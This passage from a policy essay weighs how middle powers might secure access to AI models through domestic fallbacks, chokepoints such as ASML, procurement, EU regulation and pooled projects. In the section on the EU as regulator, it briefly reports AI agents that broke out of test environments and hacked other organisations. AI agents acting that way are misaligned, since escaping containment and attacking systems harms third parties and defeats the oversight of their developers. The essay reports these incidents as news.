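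The 10 per cent gap in value matters even more. If the domestic model yielded only 1 per cent less, the requirement would cost $500 million a year. With a 20 per cent risk of a three-month cut-off, the fallback would cost slightly more, at $600 million including upkeep. If there were no gap, nobody would need a requirement, because offices could use the domestic model every day. Bulgaria's revenue agency may already be in this position for some of its work.

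The gap also differs between uses, so Allas's advice to price each one separately is sensible. Suppose the domestic model is just as good for $10 billion of routine paperwork but yields 12.5 per cent less on the other $40 billion. A national requirement to use it for everything would still lose $5 billion. A requirement that covered only paperwork would sacrifice no quality and protect that work completely, and the government could spend its fallback money on the rest.

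The figures should also change over time. If AI comes to support $200 billion of output, the fallback will be worth four times as much, though its cost may rise as more people need it. The shares lost may also grow, because a company that has reorganised around AI can't simply return to how it worked before.

### What the sum omits

The calculation includes only cut-offs that happen, but the supplier's government can also use the threat of one. Suppose Washington credibly threatened a three-month cut-off unless the country dropped a tax on American technology companies. Without a fallback, the country would lose $7.5 billion, so its government might give up a tax worth $4 billion. With a fallback, it would lose only $2.5 billion and could refuse. The fallback would then be worth having even if the models never stopped working. Washington has already suspended its technology deal with Britain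 in a dispute that included such a tax, though it did not threaten to withdraw any models.

The sum also badly undercounts security. National accounts value public hospitals largely by what they cost to run, so measured output would hardly change if the same doctors missed more diagnoses during an outage. The sum also leaves out stolen records and failed cyber defences. A cut-off would be more likely during a war or a serious trade dispute, when the country would be least able to cope, so the average loss understates the harm. These are good reasons to spend more than $250 million on a few vital services, but much weaker reasons to make other businesses, such as furniture companies, use a worse chatbot.

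Learning is harder to value. Allas points out that sovereignty can bring benefits even if the feared event never happens, because building something at home creates knowledge, skills and bargaining power. SK Telecom's engineers, for example, learned a lot from training their own models. But a nationwide requirement would need to produce almost $5 billion of such benefits a year to justify its cost, and a country could train engineers for much less by paying them to run the fallback.

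Finally, the calculation assumes that the supplier's terms stay fixed. A country that has let its alternatives disappear will probably get a worse contract next time, because the supplier knows it can't leave. If the price of foreign AI then rose by an amount equal to 1 per cent of the output it supports, the country would pay an extra $500 million a year, twice the insurance value of the fallback.

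## How much leverage middle powers have, alone and together

A country with a fallback can turn down a bad contract, but to get a good one it also needs something that American companies or officials want or would hate to lose. Leicht argues in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that a middle power needs two separate things: an economic contribution, so that AI companies find it worth serving, and strategic leverage, so that it matters to those companies' governments. A consumer market may be enough to interest the companies, but strategic leverage is scarcer.

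All three positions assume that middle powers have some. The table sets out the main candidates, with rough estimates of timing.

| Source | Who controls it | How soon a threat would hurt | Main cost of using it | Does American law already apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography | ASML, under Dutch export licences | Months for servicing, longer for new machines | Lost sales and American parts | Yes, to some machines |
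| Taiwanese chipmaking | TSMC | Weeks | American military support | Yes, through American tools |
| Korean memory | Samsung and SK Hynix | Weeks to months | Their best customers | Yes, for sales to China |
| Energy and sites | Governments and grid companies | Years, unless they shut existing sites | Future investment | Only to the chips inside |
| Industrial data | Mostly manufacturers | Years | Worse AI in their own factories | Once an American company holds it |
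| Public purchasing | Many separate authorities | When contracts expire | Dearer or weaker services | No, but trade rules do |
| Access to a large market | The EU or a national regulator | Months to years | Users lose the product | No |

### Dutch machines with American parts

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips. If any middle power can threaten the United States over AI, it should be the Netherlands. It could withhold machines from the American chip supply or let ASML sell more of them to China.

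Withholding ASML's machines would hurt other middle powers first. Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, so an embargo aimed at America would have to cover Taiwan. Chip output would fall slowly because installed machines would keep running, though refusing to service them would speed up the decline. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML’s Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn’t Give Europe Strategic Control*, an ASML division in San Diego develops and builds the light source in every machine. Washington could retaliate by blocking its export, which would make it hard for ASML to build machines for anybody.

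The other threat, to make Dutch controls on China conditional, is stronger in theory, but the US has spent years making sure that the Dutch don't make that decision alone. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* argues that the balance of leverage would shift overnight if the Dutch even hinted at such conditions.

America has blocked exports of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) chipmaking machines to China since 2019, as The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* recounts. In June 2023 the Dutch government also restricted exports of ASML's most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are an older type than EUV. IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* reports that Washington brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations. National governments control exports in the EU, and the Dutch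 couldn't expect much help from other members.

Later that year the US extended its rules to an ASML machine that the Dutch had not restricted. Washington claims authority over foreign goods that contain American technology or are made with it. Until that extension, it had exempted goods with less than 25 per cent American content, according to Bits&Chips (2023). It widened its controls on foreign-made chip equipment again in December 2024. The Netherlands was exempted only because Washington expected it to pass matching rules, according to Bits&Chips' *ASM, ASML and Nexperia not impacted by new US semicon export crackdown*.

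A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would leave the Dutch even less say over their export controls. It would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. If they don't make progress, the Commerce Department must impose the controls itself. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* presents "reasonable deadlines" as leverage in negotiations with allies. According to Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, the bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales this year, or about €9 billion a year at the third-quarter pace of €11.7 billion in total sales.

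Supporters of the MATCH Act, a US bill to curb ASML's exports, want to attach it to the annual defence bill in December. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, says the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", and the foreign ministry calls such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The Dutch parliament has written to Congress, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten is looking for European support (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

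If the bill passes anyway, the Dutch plan to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the EU. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributes this to Reuters. The Dutch probably wouldn't start with a request if they had more leverage than Washington.

The monopoly has still given the Dutch some influence. Washington negotiated with them for years when it could have acted alone sooner, and the 2024 exemption let them write their own version of the rules. But that influence is over restrictions on ASML, and it didn't keep Fable 5 running for Dutch users in June. Holding a chokepoint also doesn't seem to decide which countries get early access. When Anthropic widened Project Glasswing that month, the countries named in the press included Japan and South Korea, which supply the chip industry,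 but also Canada and Australia, which hold nothing comparable.

### Threats that work too well

Taiwan and South Korea could do more damage, and faster. American developers would notice a halt in TSMC's deliveries within weeks. But Taiwan buys its weapons from the United States and hopes for American help if China attacks, so a halt would risk its survival for better terms on software. In September 2025, Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of its office there, but suspended them within days. The US has already used its own rules to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei.

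South Korea's position is slightly more usable. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Only three companies make it in quantity: Samsung and SK Hynix, which are Korean, and Micron, which is American. Micron couldn't replace the other two quickly, but Washington would help it try to do so. South Korea also depends on the United States. Both Korean companies need American permission to bring new equipment into their large factories in China, and the country relies on American troops to deter North Korea.

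Brookings lists European, Japanese and Korean supplies of this kind but says they "should not be treated as instruments of pressure", because that would invite the confrontation a middle power wants to avoid. It prefers to make the mutual dependence visible and let it encourage restraint. This is sensible, but visible dependence didn't restrain anyone in June, when officials were thinking about hackers rather than memory chips. It might matter more in a slower dispute, such as a trade negotiation, where officials have months to hear from the companies that would lose out.

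### Energy, data and public money

Chatham House thinks energy could plausibly be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030, even in the United States, and that it may give middle powers more leverage than any other ingredient of AI. The Gulf has cheap fossil fuels, while Canada, Sweden and Finland have cold weather, which makes data centres cheaper to cool.

The length of that list weakens each host's leverage, because a company that dislikes Finland's terms can build in Sweden. A 1-gigawatt site equals about 4 per cent of the AI capacity America had in July 2026, so closing one would hurt its tenants much more than the American government. Energy is worth selling while it is scarce, but a host should settle its terms, including the price and any rights to computing power, before construction starts.

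Industrial data is harder for a government to bargain with because it mostly belongs to companies. A German minister can't easily withhold the records of a German machine-tool maker that wants to share them. Brookings suggests federated training, in which each factory trains a shared model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model. This would let competing firms pool what they know without handing over raw data. The result might be valuable to American developers, who can't easily get Chinese factory data, but it isn't unique, since China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and has about 2 million in operation, roughly 4.5 times Japan's number.

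Public purchasing is the largest sum mentioned as a source of leverage. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, or 13.6 per cent of the EU's GDP. If they spent 1 per cent of that on AI, it would come to €20 billion a year, over a third of Anthropic's annual sales. A company can also borrow against firm orders, so a government may get more from a purchase than from a grant of the same size.

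However, more than 250,000 separate authorities spend this money, and most of it goes on things like roads, medicines and school meals. A hospital in Lisbon, for example, chooses its own records software and has good reason to choose the one its doctors like. Brookings therefore wants governments to commit a fixed share of spending in chosen categories, such as telecommunications and defence, and to open those tenders to Japanese and Korean suppliers too. The Commission's Cloud and AI Development Act, proposed in June 2026, would only add criteria other than price to tenders, and Brookings doubts that the draft will change many decisions. World Trade Organization rules also limit discrimination against some foreign suppliers, with exceptions for security.

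Purchasing on this scale could support a European cloud company. But a threat to buy elsewhere would put little pressure on a frontier developer for now, because the developer knows that the buyers have no equally good alternative.

### The EU as regulator

The AI Act gives the EU more direct leverage over American developers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can now inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's current sales, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

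The first cases may come soon. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October, including whether the agents had affected anyone in the EU. Proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirms only that it is assessing the replies.

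The Act may not cover the two incidents, because it exempts research and both took place during testing. People familiar with the case say the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute that reading.

Even a clear victory wouldn't give Europe much to trade for access. If the Commission barred Fable 5 from the market, European hospitals would lose access to it, as they did in June because of Washington. The threat is credible only where users have a good substitute, which is another reason to maintain one. The Commission must also justify its decisions under the Act, and the companies can challenge them in the EU's courts. It would struggle to defend a fine there if it had openly offered to drop it in return for early access to new models.

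The United States can also retaliate. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies over the EU's digital rules, and named Mistral among the possible targets. Leicht also warns that developers may stop offering their full range of products in a country if compliance costs rise far enough.

The power to demand answers may turn out to be the most useful part. Australia waited almost three months for OpenAI to report the attack on its Medicare portal, whereas the European Commission can question a developer directly and punish a false reply. The Commission can do this because developers want access to the EU market, and Portugal benefits as a member state without having any chokepoint of its own.

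### Four attempts at pooling

The Dutch had little European backing in 2023 and are now seeking much more. Whether countries can do better together depends partly on what they attempt. Europe has pooled money and technology many times, with very different results.

| Project | Who paid | Who decided | What it delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus (1970) | Governments, mostly through loans repayable from sales, and the companies | One consortium of aircraft makers | An airliner in service in 1974, and more deliveries than Boeing by 2003 |
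| Galileo (approved 2002) | Mostly the EU budget, after a plan for private finance collapsed in 2007 | EU governments and the Commission, with the European Space Agency | First services in December 2016, eight years late |
| EuroHPC (2018) | The EU and participating countries, roughly half each | A joint body of the EU and those countries | Large supercomputers from 2022, including JUPITER in 2025 |
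| Gaia-X (2019) | Members' fees and some national grants | An association with hundreds of members | Standards and pilot projects |

Gaia-X was supposed to connect European cloud and data services into a federation that could compete with the large American providers. Brookings blames its failure on diffuse governance, limited capital and the lack of a product that any one party was responsible for. Gaia-X's members also wanted different things. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all joined, and Scaleway, a French cloud company and founding member, left in 2021.

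Airbus had a product, a balance sheet and customers, including the state-owned Air France, which flew the first A300. It still went for more than a year in the mid-1970s with hardly any orders, and it broke into the American market only after lending four aircraft to Eastern Air Lines, which then bought 23. The governments had to keep paying throughout. Britain had already left in 1969, but the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed on to make the wings. A project can therefore survive a country's withdrawal if the people with the skills remain.

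Airbus was also willing to use foreign parts. The first A300s flew with American engines from General Electric, much as JUPITER runs on Nvidia chips. Using American parts exposed both projects to American export rules, but it produced a working airliner and a working supercomputer.

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, shows that even a badly run project can succeed if somebody keeps funding it. When private investors wouldn't take on the risk, the EU paid for the project itself, partly with unspent farm money. The United States also objected, because Galileo's planned signal overlapped with a military GPS signal and American forces couldn't have jammed one without jamming the other. The dispute was settled in 2004, when the EU agreed to change the signal. Europe still needed GPS even after it had its own system. When Galileo failed for nearly a week in July 2019, most people never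 noticed because their phones kept using GPS.

The successes had a defined product, a body that had to deliver it, and public funding that continued through delays. They also had time, which is the main reason to be careful with the comparison. An airliner sells for decades and a navigation signal is still useful if it arrives eight years late, but a frontier model that late would be obsolete. Airbus is therefore poor evidence for a joint frontier project and better evidence for joint investment in things that stay useful for longer, such as power lines, secure data centres and trained engineers.

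EuroHPC is the closest precedent for a pooled fallback. It was able to deliver large computers within about four years of its founding because it bought ordinary machines from experienced suppliers. Countries that share the cost of a system also share its computing time, an arrangement that a finance minister can easily explain. A pooled fallback could divide costs and computing time in the same way. Woodward and Rogoyski include pooled regional capability in their strategy for states that can't afford enough on their own.

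### Declarations and budgets

Most of the newer coalitions look more like Gaia-X than Airbus.

Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 with a joint declaration of intent on AI. The two countries complement each other fairly well, since Canada has researchers and energy and Germany has industrial customers. But a declaration of intent doesn't commit either government to spend anything. The alliance's value will depend on whether it produces a shared computer or a joint order that a company can borrow against.

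The British Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on a Manchester Compact covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. If the United States signed and kept to it, Australia might hear about another Medicare breach sooner, but the compact wouldn't give anyone a right to use a model. It is only a proposal so far, and the G20 includes both the United States and China.

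The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and, since June 2026, the EU. Brookings credits it with helping members to resist Chinese pressure. But in August Reuters saw a draft letter in which the State Department would tell signatories that they can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target seems to be a Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan has joined both that organisation and Pax Silica. The wording could apply equally to a club of middle powers. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter.

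National and EU programmes have firmer funding. EuroHPC has machines running, the EU has opened its call for gigafactories, and Japan's Noetra has investment from 44 companies and organisations. Brookings proposes starting a wider coalition with a joint project around Noetra's work on robots. A few governments and industrial firms would pay for the project and commit in advance to buy the results. Members would get access in proportion to what they put in, and major decisions would need a supermajority, so no single country could block them. The proposal has the features that Gaia-X lacked, but no government has signed up so far.

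### Countries with nothing to withhold

Much of this is of little use to a country like Rwanda or Portugal. Finding a chokepoint, as Winter-Levy recommends, is easier for middle powers already deeply embedded in AI supply chains than for those mainly exposed to AI's effects. Even Taiwan needed decades to become indispensable in semiconductors. The Dutch experience also suggests that a chokepoint is less valuable than it looks, because it attracts a superpower's attention.

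Some middle powers have less to bargain with, but most of what they need doesn't depend on bargaining. Anyone can download open weights and test a fallback. Their governments can also concentrate on using AI well, as Singapore has done and as Leicht and Ball recommend.

Countries can also buy together. Countries in Latin America and the Caribbean have done this with vaccines since the late 1970s, through a fund run by the Pan American Health Organization, a regional health agency. The fund combines their orders so that small countries pay the same price as large ones. A group of health ministries could buy AI in a similar way, under one contract that lets each ministry switch suppliers. The discount would depend on how much the supplier wanted their business, and the contract would not stop a US order restricting exports. However, the group could also split the cost of two servers in different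 countries, each with a tested open-weight model. The US government would have to agree only to the sale of the chips.
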